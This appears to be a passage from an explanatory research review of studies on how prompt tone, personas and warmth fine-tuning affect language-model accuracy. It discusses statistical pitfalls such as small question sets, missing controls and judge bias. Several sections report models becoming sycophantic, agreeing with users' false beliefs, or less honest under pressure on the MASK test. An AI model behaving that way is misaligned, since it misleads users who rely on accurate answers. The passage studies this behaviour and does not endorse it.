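$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nR},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the chance of a right answer varies from question to question, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ measures how much repeated answers to one question vary. Increasing $R$ shrinks only the second term. GPT-4o scored almost the same every time, so that term was already small, and a thousand runs would have left the standard error close to 5.4 points.

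(The contrast in tone was also weaker than the labels suggest. Every prompt, including the very rude ones, contained the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question.")

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a longer paper with the same main title as the earlier one, reports a second round of tests from February 2026. GPT-4o scored between 80.4% and 82.6% on what seem to be the same 50 questions. Neutral prompts did worst, and the gap between very rude and very polite prompts had shrunk from 4 points to 0.4. In the run-level tests, very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 but significantly better in 2026.

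If the questions were the same, the choice of questions can't explain this reversal. OpenAI may have changed the model it served under the same name, or runs made close together may resemble one another more than runs made months apart. Either way, the small p-values from ten runs made the result look much more likely to hold up than it was.

### The same model on more questions

The 2026 paper also used a larger set of 570 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The five original tones kept their opening phrases, and the model again had to answer with a single letter. In a separate experiment, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used the 570-question set with new opening phrases and told the models to show their reasoning step by step. GPT-4o took part in all four tests:

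| Test of GPT-4o | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 2025 | 80.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| 50 questions, 2026 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| 570 questions, letter only | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| 570 questions, step by step | 88.5% | 87.8% | 88.2% |

The letter-only test on 570 questions is the best check of the original claim, because it used the same model and phrases with over eleven times as many questions. In that test, very rude prompts scored 0.2 points higher than very polite ones. Across the four tests, neutral prompts ranked first once, second once and last twice, which is roughly what we'd expect if tone made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy.

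Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested very polite and very rude phrases from the original study on three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They used 1,446 MMLU questions from six subjects and correctly based their margins of error on differences between questions.

Very rude prompts tended to do slightly worse. The other tone was more accurate in 27 of the 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts, usually by less than two points. These 36 comparisons are not independent, because each set of very rude answers appears in two of them. Of all 54 comparisons between two tones within a subject, only four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

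Cai and colleagues say that the effects fade when they pool the subjects, but one effect remains significant after a strict correction for all 18 pooled comparisons. Over 1,015 humanities questions, Llama was 1.9 points more accurate with neutral prompts than with very rude ones (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.1). So rudeness probably makes this model a little less accurate on such questions.

They suggest that the original study reached a different conclusion because it had so few questions. They didn't test GPT-4o itself, so their results alone don't rule out that GPT-4o responds differently to rudeness. The 570-question test makes that much less likely.

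Older models may have been more sensitive to tone. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin et al., 2024) tested prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese and found that impolite ones often reduced performance. According to Dobariya and Kumar's summary, very rude prompts made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B less accurate. But GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, did about as well with the rudest of eight prompts (76.5%) as with the politest (75.8%).

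### Large effects that cancel out

Wording may affect individual answers even when the average difference is small. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 difficult science questions, asking each question 100 times in every condition. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

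On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between a prompt that said "Please" and one that gave an order. On another, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. These effects largely cancelled out when averaged over all the questions. Across two models and three pass marks, only one difference was significant. When the prompt said "Please", the share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly at least 51 times in 100 was 6.6 points higher. For GPT-4o, that share was 4 points higher with the order, but the difference was not significant.

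A hundred attempts per question are enough to rule out sampling noise as the cause of a 60-point difference, but not to show that politeness caused it. If a model is about equally likely to give either of two answers, almost any change in wording might change which one it favors. Meincke and colleagues didn't test this by comparing two equally polite wordings.

This helps explain how a 50-question test can show a difference by chance. Suppose changing a phrase alters the result on a tenth of the questions, in random directions. The standard error of the difference between two phrases is then $\sqrt{0.1/50}$, or 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of two questions (4 points) could easily be noise.

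The answer-format instruction had a more consistent effect than politeness. The standard prompt asked the model to reply with "The correct answer is" followed by the answer. Removing that line lowered the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 points in GPT-4o and 12.1 in GPT-4o mini. The "Please" and "I order" prompts scored about the same as the prompt without the line, so they apparently lacked it too. GPT-4o mini did 14.6 points worse by this measure with "Please" than with the standard prompt, and someone comparing the two might blame politeness for a drop that was mostly due to the missing line.

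### Models that do react to tone

Dobariya and Kumar tested four models on 570 questions and added two extreme tones to the original five. In one, the user flattered the model extravagantly, and in the other, the user threatened to destroy it. Extreme tones had effects too large to dismiss in two of the four models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score fell from 70.9% with neutral prompts to 60.5% with flattering ones, 64.2% with threatening ones and 67.0% with very rude ones. Its answers were practically identical on every run, so the researchers couldn't use run-level tests and compared the tones question by question. All three drops remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5-nano's score fell from 82.4% to 71.2% with threatening prompts. The researchers tested that drop only at run level, but it is over 60 questions, more than four standard errors even if we treat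 the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, scored slightly higher when threatened, at 90.7% against 89.4%. It received the same questions and phrases as Flash Lite, so different prompts can't explain why the two models responded differently.

Both sensitive models had looked quite different on the 50-question set. Flash Lite scored 92% with very rude prompts and 84% with neutral ones, a difference in the opposite direction from its MMLU result. That gap is four questions, and four changed questions would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. GPT-5-nano scored above 99% in every tone, so the ceiling described earlier would have hidden any benefit, and questions this easy may not have revealed much harm either. Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless suggest from these scores that more advanced models are unaffected by tone.

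### What changes along with the tone

A rude phrase can change an answer for reasons other than its rudeness. It may be longer than the polite phrase, contain an extra instruction, or lead the model to spend more or less time reasoning.

Kumar and Dobariya controlled for phrase length by keeping all seven of their openings between 18 and 25 words. With GPT-4o, accuracy varied by only 1.2 points across the tones, from 87.8% to 89.0%. Reply length varied much more, averaging 223 tokens with rude prompts, 277 with polite ones and 291 with flattering ones. Customers pay by the token, so longer replies cost them more even if accuracy doesn't change.

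But the rude opening included the instruction "Do not waste my time or give any extra text," which is a request for a shorter reply in any tone. The very rude opening also called for an answer without commentary, and the polite one included an instruction to evaluate the question carefully. Even the neutral opening called for a single letter, while the system prompt called for step-by-step reasoning. The experiment shows that these openings change the length of replies, but not how much of the change comes from tone.

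*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports the opposite, that non-polite prompts produce over 14 more output tokens on average than polite ones. The contradiction would make sense if most of those non-polite prompts simply lacked courtesies but didn't order the model to be brief.

Reasoning effort is harder to separate from tone. When Kumar and Dobariya asked the models to show their reasoning, tone had almost no effect on the two that had been sensitive to it. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across all seven tones.

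| Model | Letter only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3–81.3% | 87.8–89.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2–82.4% | 86.2–87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4–90.7% | 87.7–90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5–73.0% | 85.3–88.3% |

One possible explanation is that a threat or extravagant flattery disrupts a quick answer, whereas a model that works through the problem has time to recover. Another is that hostile phrases lead some models to do less reasoning unless the prompt explicitly requires it. Dobariya and Kumar similarly propose that tone directs a model into a faster or slower mode of reasoning, though they call the details speculative. Comparing the two experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the threats and flattery were worded differently in each, and the Gemini models' hidden reasoning was switched off in the step-by-step experiment.

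Longer replies aren't reliably more accurate. In the step-by-step experiment, Flash Lite was most accurate with neutral prompts, which also produced its shortest replies, averaging about 1,220 tokens. Its replies to polite prompts averaged almost 2,200 tokens and were slightly less accurate.

Flash Lite was least accurate with rude prompts, scoring 3 points lower than with neutral ones. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it got right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the rude one. On about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. On a physics problem about a launch from a moving truck, its reply to the rude prompt was 435 tokens long, applied a standard formula and treated the truck's speed as irrelevant. With the neutral prompt, it wrote over 10,000 tokens and got the right answer.

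These cases suggest how a demand for an immediate answer might lower accuracy, but they leave out the questions Flash Lite got right only with the rude prompt. The net loss of 17 questions implies that there were about eight of these. A split of 25 losses to 8 gains would happen by chance about once in 200 tests. That would be strong evidence if the comparison had been chosen in advance, but this was the widest gap among 21 possible pairs of tones.

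### Personas change more than manner

A persona prompt can set the model's manner and also tell it what it knows, which mistakes to avoid and how thorough to be. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to assign such personas.

*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic benchmarks, and that personas such as a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced it. A model told to be a toddler may get a physics question wrong because it is playing the part well, so the drop does not necessarily mean that an unsophisticated manner makes a model less capable.

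Hu and colleagues found that even expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy was 71.6% without an added persona, 68.0% with a label of about five tokens such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. They used all 14,042 questions, so the standard error of each figure is less than 0.4 points, and the choice of questions can't explain the 3.6-point drop with the short label.

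Reply length can't explain it either, because the model didn't write any replies. After each question, Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer, so the persona couldn't make the model ramble or cut its reasoning short.

Other explanations are possible because the longer descriptions add instructions as well as words. For example, the full mathematician persona tells the model to double-check every operation and watch for sign errors. Hu and colleagues didn't test 150 tokens of irrelevant text, so they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what the description says.

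Without a persona, each model also kept its default system prompt, if it had one, and the persona presumably replaced it. With an empty system prompt, Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.4, so some of Llama's drop with a persona may come from losing the default prompt.

The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. With an expert persona matched to the subject, accuracy fell by 1.4 points in Mistral-7B, 2.7 in Qwen2.5-7B and 22 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge should have scored around 25% by guessing, so Llama may instead have favoured one answer letter almost regardless of the question. The persona used for those subjects was a highly capable, helpful assistant, and it reduced Llama's score on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%. It seems very unlikely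 that this persona made Llama lose access to its knowledge of social science in particular, so part of the measured harm probably comes from the scoring method.

Hu and colleagues had Mistral-7B score its own full written answers with and without the mathematician persona, and it rated the persona's answers higher in 68 of 100 cases. On a separate benchmark, a stronger model gave Mistral's mathematics answers 9.05 out of 10 without the persona and 6.10 with it. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral gave higher scores to longer, more elaborate answers even when they were wrong. To address this, they showed the judge both answers together, in both orders, and counted a win for the persona only if it won both times.

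*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The answers averaged 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with the best method of choosing a role for each question. But these roles raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55.

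The average again hid changes in opposite directions, this time between qualities of an answer rather than between questions. The answers with roles were also much longer, with more caveats and technical terms. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may give higher scores to long or professional-sounding text, in which case part of the gain in depth would be due to length. The accuracy score fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01, so there's little sign that the expert roles made the answers more correct.

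### What each study can rule out

Chance is a good explanation for the dispute about rudeness and GPT-4o, since the advantage of rude prompts almost vanished when the same researchers used more questions. It doesn't explain why threats had opposite effects on Flash and Flash Lite, which received identical prompts. The difference between Llama and Gemini on Cai and colleagues' humanities questions is probably also real. Compared with neutral prompts, very rude ones lowered Llama's score by 1.9 points and raised Gemini's by 0.5, and the gap between those effects is about 2.7 standard errors.

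The studies' prompts ask for different things, which is the best explanation for why the studies disagree about reply length and for at least part of their disagreement about personas. A "rude" prompt was an insult in one experiment and an order to be brief in another, and "expert" prompts ranged from a five-token label to a paragraph of working instructions.

| Study | Can rule out | Cannot rule out |
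|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar, 50 questions | Variation between runs in one session | An accident of which questions they used |
| Dobariya and Kumar, 570 questions | Chance, for extreme tones in Flash Lite; different prompts as the reason Flash and Flash Lite disagree | Effects of wording other than tone |
| Cai and colleagues | Large average effects of their phrases in the three models they tested | A different response in GPT-4o |
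| Meincke and colleagues | Chance variation in repeated answers, for the largest effects on single questions | The same effects from any rewording |
| Kumar and Dobariya | Length of the opening phrase | Instructions within the phrase |
| Hu and colleagues | Choice of questions; length of the reply | Extra instructions, the lost default prompt, a bias toward certain letters |
| Xiao and colleagues | A uniform change in every quality they scored | A judge that rewards length |

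Kumar and Dobariya attribute sensitivity to tone to RLHF, which they say teaches models to treat politeness as a cue for a particular style of response. They may be right, but neither of their 2026 studies tested a version of Flash or Flash Lite from before preference training, so the difference between the two models can't confirm this explanation.

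## Warmth by instruction compared with warmth by fine-tuning

Ibrahim and colleagues made the same language models warmer by fine-tuning and by a system prompt. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, while the prompt had weaker and less consistent effects. The study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, is the main evidence that warmth makes models less accurate. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues repeated parts of it with an extra control and concluded that much of the loss in accuracy came from the training data rather than the warmth.

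### Training five models to be warm

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users donated. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations by keyword into refusals, factual questions, creative requests, technical requests, advice and everything else, then sampled equally from each group to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to make every reply warmer while keeping its exact meaning and factual accuracy, and checked 50 of the rewrites.

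The researchers took five models that had already been tuned (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o) and fine-tuned them further on the rewritten conversations. In the model names, "B" stands for billions of parameters. Scores on SocioT, the disputed warmth measure, rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer than the originals', so the evidence that the training increased warmth doesn't depend on SocioT alone.

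The test had 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, 500 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, 500 medical questions from MedQA, and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for task and model.

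In a summary for general readers, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models will confirm that it's a hoax, but a warmer model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

The researchers then added sentences about the user to the same questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad ("I'm feeling down about everything lately") and shrank to 5.2 when the user admired the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

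In another version, the user also stated a wrong answer, and the warm models' error rate was then 11.0 points higher than the originals'. It was already 7.6 points higher when the user stated no false belief, so by the researchers' own definition, only the remaining 3.4 points measure extra sycophancy. Both figures come from one regression in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

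### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstract of the *Nature* article says that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the originals, which is hard to square with an average of 7.43. The detailed results in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint explain most of the discrepancy. This table gives the increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks:

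| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

The full results cover 18 conditions for each model. The increase reaches 10 points in just over a third of them and exceeds 20 only in Qwen-32B. The "10 to 30" range therefore applies to the larger effects, mostly in two models. The average increase on plain questions is 7.43 points.

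The effect of sadness also varied between models, which the averages don't show. Sadness greatly widened the gap in Qwen-32B and both Llamas, but narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The study's support for the claim that warm chatbots do worst with sad users therefore does not extend to GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models.

### Length, ability and cold training

Ibrahim and colleagues considered several other explanations for the errors, including reply length. Warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. The marking could have exaggerated this difference. GPT-4o was instructed to accept a reply if any part of it matched the correct answer, so longer replies had more chances to pass. But adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

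A general loss of ability doesn't explain the errors either. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training affects how models balance accuracy against other aims in open-ended conversation but leaves their underlying ability mostly intact.

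Refusals may account for a small part of the effect. The researchers left them out of the error rates on three of the four tasks. Across all conditions, the original Llama-70B declined 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version declined 50. If the warm version got all the extra prompts it answered wrong, they would add at most 4 points to its error rate on medical questions, or about 1 point averaged over the four tasks.

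For the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and unemotional replies. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

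This control has gaps. Mistral-Small had the largest increase in errors on plain questions, but the researchers did not train a cold version of it or of Llama-8B. They also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one (a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 0.25) because it was less stable, and the cold model may have changed less for that reason alone.

GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm versions. The control therefore compares warm training with cold training, and nobody trained a model on the original ChatGPT replies.

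### The same instructions as a system prompt

A company that wants a friendlier chatbot can write an instruction more easily than it can retrain a model. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), a press release about the study, makes clear that the researchers retrained the chatbots. The researchers' own summary for general readers refers to models "programmed to respond in a warm tone", which readers could easily take to mean a system prompt.

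Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o a system prompt with the same warmth instructions that GPT-4o had followed when rewriting the replies. They told the models to communicate as if they were the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings, offer reassurance and use "we". They also told the models to change only their style, but left out the rewriting prompt's instruction to preserve all factual details.

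The researchers describe the effects of warmth instructions as similar to those of training but smaller and less consistent. They report that accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B when users stated a false belief. In the preprint's table, which averages over the four tasks, the largest drops are 11.8 points for Qwen-32B and 3.7 for Llama-70B. The 14- and 12-point figures may come from single tasks, although the caption reporting them describes its data as aggregates.

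The table also shows how different the two models were. The next figures give the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points, averaged over the preprint's nine versions of each question (one plain and eight with a sentence about the user or the stakes).

| Model | User's false belief | Warm prompt | Warm training | Cold training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Absent | +2.3 | −5.7 | +5.6 |
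| Llama-70B | Stated | −0.3 | −7.0 | +6.4 |
| Qwen-32B | Absent | −3.2 | −10.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-32B | Stated | −9.5 | −17.2 | −0.4 |

The warm prompt made Llama-70B more accurate in 15 of its 18 conditions and Qwen-32B less accurate in all 18. With two models and opposite results, we can't say what a warm prompt does to accuracy in general.

When the user stated a false belief, the warm prompt's effect on Qwen-32B was 6.3 points worse (9.5 minus 3.2) and the training's effect was 6.4 points worse (17.2 minus 10.8). In Llama-70B, the prompt's effect was 2.6 points worse and the training's was 1.3 points worse. By this measure, the prompt increased sycophancy about as much as training did in Qwen-32B and more in Llama-70B. Training did more harm overall because it also made the models worse at questions where the user had stated no belief. These are averages from only two models, without margins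 of error, but they suggest that prompting has a weaker effect than training on general accuracy and may not have a weaker effect on sycophancy.

### Whether the prompted models were equally warm

If the prompted models were less warm than the trained ones, we would expect them to show less harm even if the method itself made no difference. The comparison would then not separate the effect of the method from the effect of how warm the models were. The article's main text and the preprint give warmth scores for the trained models but not for the prompted ones, so readers can't tell whether the two groups were equally warm.

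Ibrahim and colleagues saved versions of the open models after every half pass through the fine-tuning data, so they could have made a fair comparison between a prompted model and a fine-tuned version that scored equally warm. Without that match, the results cover only one particular prompt and one particular amount of training, and they don't show that an instruction is a safer way to reach a given level of warmth.

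### Eight prompts and two models

Shi and colleagues tested a wider range of instructions, giving GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B eight system prompts. The first four increased in warmth, from a minimal prompt for direct, concise answers without emotional language, through light and moderate versions, to an extreme prompt that made emotional connection the highest priority. The fifth was Ibrahim and colleagues' warm prompt, which Shi and colleagues call "global warmth" because its instruction to be warm applies everywhere. The other three put accuracy first or limited warmth to questions where it was suitable.

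On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell with each successive prompt, from 91.5% under the minimal prompt to 89.6%, 87.8%, 86.1% and finally 84.6% under global warmth. Llama scored 39.0%, 43.6%, 39.4% and 39.0% on the first four prompts and 64.6% under global warmth. Compared with the minimal prompt, global warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about 7 points and raised Llama's by almost 26. Both changes are far too large to come from the choice of questions.

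Results on other tasks also differed between the models:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, minimal | GPT-4o-mini, global warmth | Llama-8B, minimal | Llama-8B, global warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.5% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 82.0% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| MedQA | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.0% | 42.6% |
| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | 60.9% | 63.3% | 43.4% | 21.7% |
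| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 12.0% | 44.0% | 50.4% | 38.4% |
| CounselBench empathy, 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 4.34 | 3.47 | 4.67 |

Llama's gain in mathematics probably has little to do with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model on the same benchmark when they asked it to reason step by step. Shi and colleagues instead asked for a structured answer containing a bare number, which may have led Llama to skip its working. They suggest that the detailed warm prompt helped it organise its reasoning. The extreme prompt scored slightly higher for empathy (4.69 against 4.67) but brought no gain, so something other than warmth in the longer, detailed prompt probably helped.

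GPT-4o-mini's drop on TriviaQA is also suspect. The extreme prompt made its counselling replies more empathetic than global warmth did (4.73 against 4.34), but lowered its TriviaQA score by only 1.2 points, compared with 11.2 for global warmth. If warmth itself caused the errors, we would expect the extreme prompt to cause the larger drop. Shi and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer and acknowledge that a correct paraphrase could fail, so the casual style that global warmth calls for may have lowered the score without making the model less knowledgeable.

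The minimal prompt also affects the comparison, because it is an instruction to be plain rather than a default. GPT-4o-mini solved 68.7% of programming problems under the minimal prompt, and 83.9% under both global warmth and the prompt that put accuracy first. The gain seems to come from dropping the minimal prompt, but someone who compared only that prompt with global warmth would have credited warmth.

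Global warmth barely changed sycophancy. On multiple-choice opinion questions, GPT-4o-mini picked the user's view 93.1% of the time under the minimal prompt and 92.4% under global warmth. Agreement was already so high that warmth could hardly raise it. There was more room to lower it, and the accuracy-first prompt reduced Llama's agreement from 96.3% to 77.2%.

### Training on the original replies

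Shi and colleagues then added the control missing from the *Nature* study. They built a larger ShareGPT set of 15,870 conversations and made three versions of it. The first kept the original ChatGPT replies, the second contained replies rewritten with the global warmth prompt, and in the third, the tone varied with the subject. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on each version with identical settings.

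The original replies often did as much damage as the warm ones. These are the results on the three question sets that both studies used:

| Model | Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 82% | 73% | 76% |
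| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TruthfulQA | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TriviaQA | 49% | 35% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | MedQA | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Across these nine rows, training on warm replies lowered scores by an average of 5.9 points, close to what Ibrahim and colleagues found on plain questions. But training on the original replies lowered them by 6.3 points. Without this control, a reader would have attributed the whole loss to warmth.

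Training on the warm replies made the models warmer, raising their CounselBench scores 0.96 to 1.30 points above those of the versions trained on the original replies. Shi and colleagues therefore increased empathy a great deal while barely changing average accuracy. Individual rows are less certain, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points and each version of each model was trained only once.

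The "no-tone" control still has ChatGPT's tone, because it uses the original replies, which ChatGPT wrote after its own preference training. Training on these replies lowered all three models' empathy scores by 0.22 to 0.91 points. The control separates the effect of the warm rewriting from the effect of training on the conversations, but it doesn't compare warmth with an absence of tone.

Shi and colleagues attribute the shared damage to distribution shift, meaning that the training text differs from what the tests require. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while most of the tests use single questions. One sample reply in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint fits this explanation. They asked the warm Mistral-Small, in a single message, who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The model first apologised for "the mix-up earlier", though there had been no earlier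 exchange, and then wrongly named John Swinney. The apology sounds warm, but the model may also have learned it from replies in the middle of long conversations.

### Prompt and training in the same model

Shi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B in both experiments, so their results allow the comparison of doses that the *Nature* study doesn't. Each figure is the change from the original model under the minimal prompt, in percentage points except on CounselBench:

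| Test | Global warmth prompt | Warm ShareGPT training |
|---|---|---|
| CounselBench empathy, 1 to 5 | +1.19 | +0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | −16 | −9 |
| MedQA | −12 | −3 |
| Medical-o1 | −22 | −2 |
| MASK | −12 | −8 |
| TriviaQA | +3 | −6 |
| GSM8K | +26 | +2 |

By this measure, the prompt made Llama warmer than fine-tuning did, and it had larger effects, good or bad, on six of the seven tests. The *Nature* study therefore doesn't establish that instructions always change a model less than fine-tuning does.

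The comparison is too rough for small differences to mean much, since the original model scored 55% on MedQA in one experiment and 59% in the other. The trained Llama also seems to have received the minimal prompt during testing. The original Llama's scores in the training tables match its scores under that prompt on every test except MedQA, and Shi and colleagues say they used the same prompt to test their reinforcement learning model. If so, the trained Llama gained its 0.81 points while instructed to avoid emotional language. It may have been warmer under an ordinary prompt, and any harm that came with the warmth may have been greater too.

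### Training on the tested tasks

If distribution shift caused the damage, training data closer to the tests should cause less of it. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples from ten sources, including the training sections of GSM8K and MedQA, and used GPT-4o to write two versions of the answers. In one version, GPT-4o answered every example under the global warmth prompt. In the "adaptive" version, its tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

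Warm training now did almost no harm on the three shared question sets. No model lost more than 3 points on any of them. But the models hardly became warmer either. Their CounselBench scores changed by +0.14 in Llama, +0.09 in DeepSeek and −0.39 in Qwen, compared with gains of 0.81 and 0.94 for Llama and DeepSeek after ShareGPT training. A warmth intervention that barely raises warmth can't show that warmth is harmless. (CounselBench covers only mental-health questions, and other evaluators rated the warm-trained models higher more consistently, so the true dose may have been larger.)

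This experiment also lacks a control that leaves the tone unchanged. Training on similar questions might have offset some of the harm from the warm style, and only such a control could show whether it did.

The honesty test, MASK, gives the best evidence here that uniform warmth does harm. It pressures a model to contradict what it believes, for example by asking for an article that calls the Moon landing a hoax. Among the warm-trained models, honesty fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. Among the adaptive models, it fell by only 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, and rose by 20 in Qwen. The warm models were also less honest than the adaptive ones in all three ShareGPT comparisons. Six results in the same direction are hard to dismiss, even though the test has only 125 questions and the adaptive data taught models when to be firm as well as how to sound.

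Shi and colleagues also tested whether warm models do worse when users express emotion, using 1,664 questions with a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence added before or after. The emotional sentences lowered the warm Llama's TriviaQA score by 5 points and the original Llama's by 4, and had little effect on the warm Llama's TruthfulQA and MedQA scores. In the *Nature* study, the warm version of the same model did almost as well as the original when users didn't express sadness, but 13 points worse when they did. Shi and colleagues' test is a weak test of that finding because it used the models trained on the 4,803 examples, which were scarcely warmer than the originals on CounselBench, instead of the warmer ShareGPT models.

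### One reinforcement learning run

Shi and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning. The model generated eight responses to each prompt from an empathy dataset, and another language model scored them for empathy. The reward combined this score with smaller terms for length and general quality. The researchers then tested a version saved after 500 training steps.

Its CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and MASK honesty from 26% to 20%, while mathematics and TruthfulQA stayed the same and MedQA rose by 2 points. The TriviaQA drop, on 500 questions, is of borderline statistical significance, and the MASK drop, on 125 questions, could easily be chance.

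Shi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They used one model, one reward and one run, and didn't train a second copy with a reward that ignored empathy, so any loss could come from reinforcement learning on this data rather than from rewarding empathy. Still, the experiment is the closest either study came to the process that gives commercial models their tone, although a model rather than people assigned the scores.

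### Why the two controls disagree

Cold training on ShareGPT conversations did little harm in the *Nature* study, but training on the original replies did clear harm in Shi and colleagues' study. Part of the explanation is that the controls measure different things. Let $D$ be the change in accuracy from training on the original replies, $W$ the further change from rewriting them warmly, and $C$ the further change from rewriting them coldly. If these effects simply add up, subtracting each study's control from its warm result gives

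$$(D+W)-(D+C)=W-C \qquad\text{and}\qquad (D+W)-D=W.$$

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the first difference, and Shi and colleagues measured the second. If a cold, concise style improves accuracy, $C$ is positive and the study by Ibrahim and colleagues overstates the harm of warmth. Cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy by about 6 points, which suggests that this does happen.

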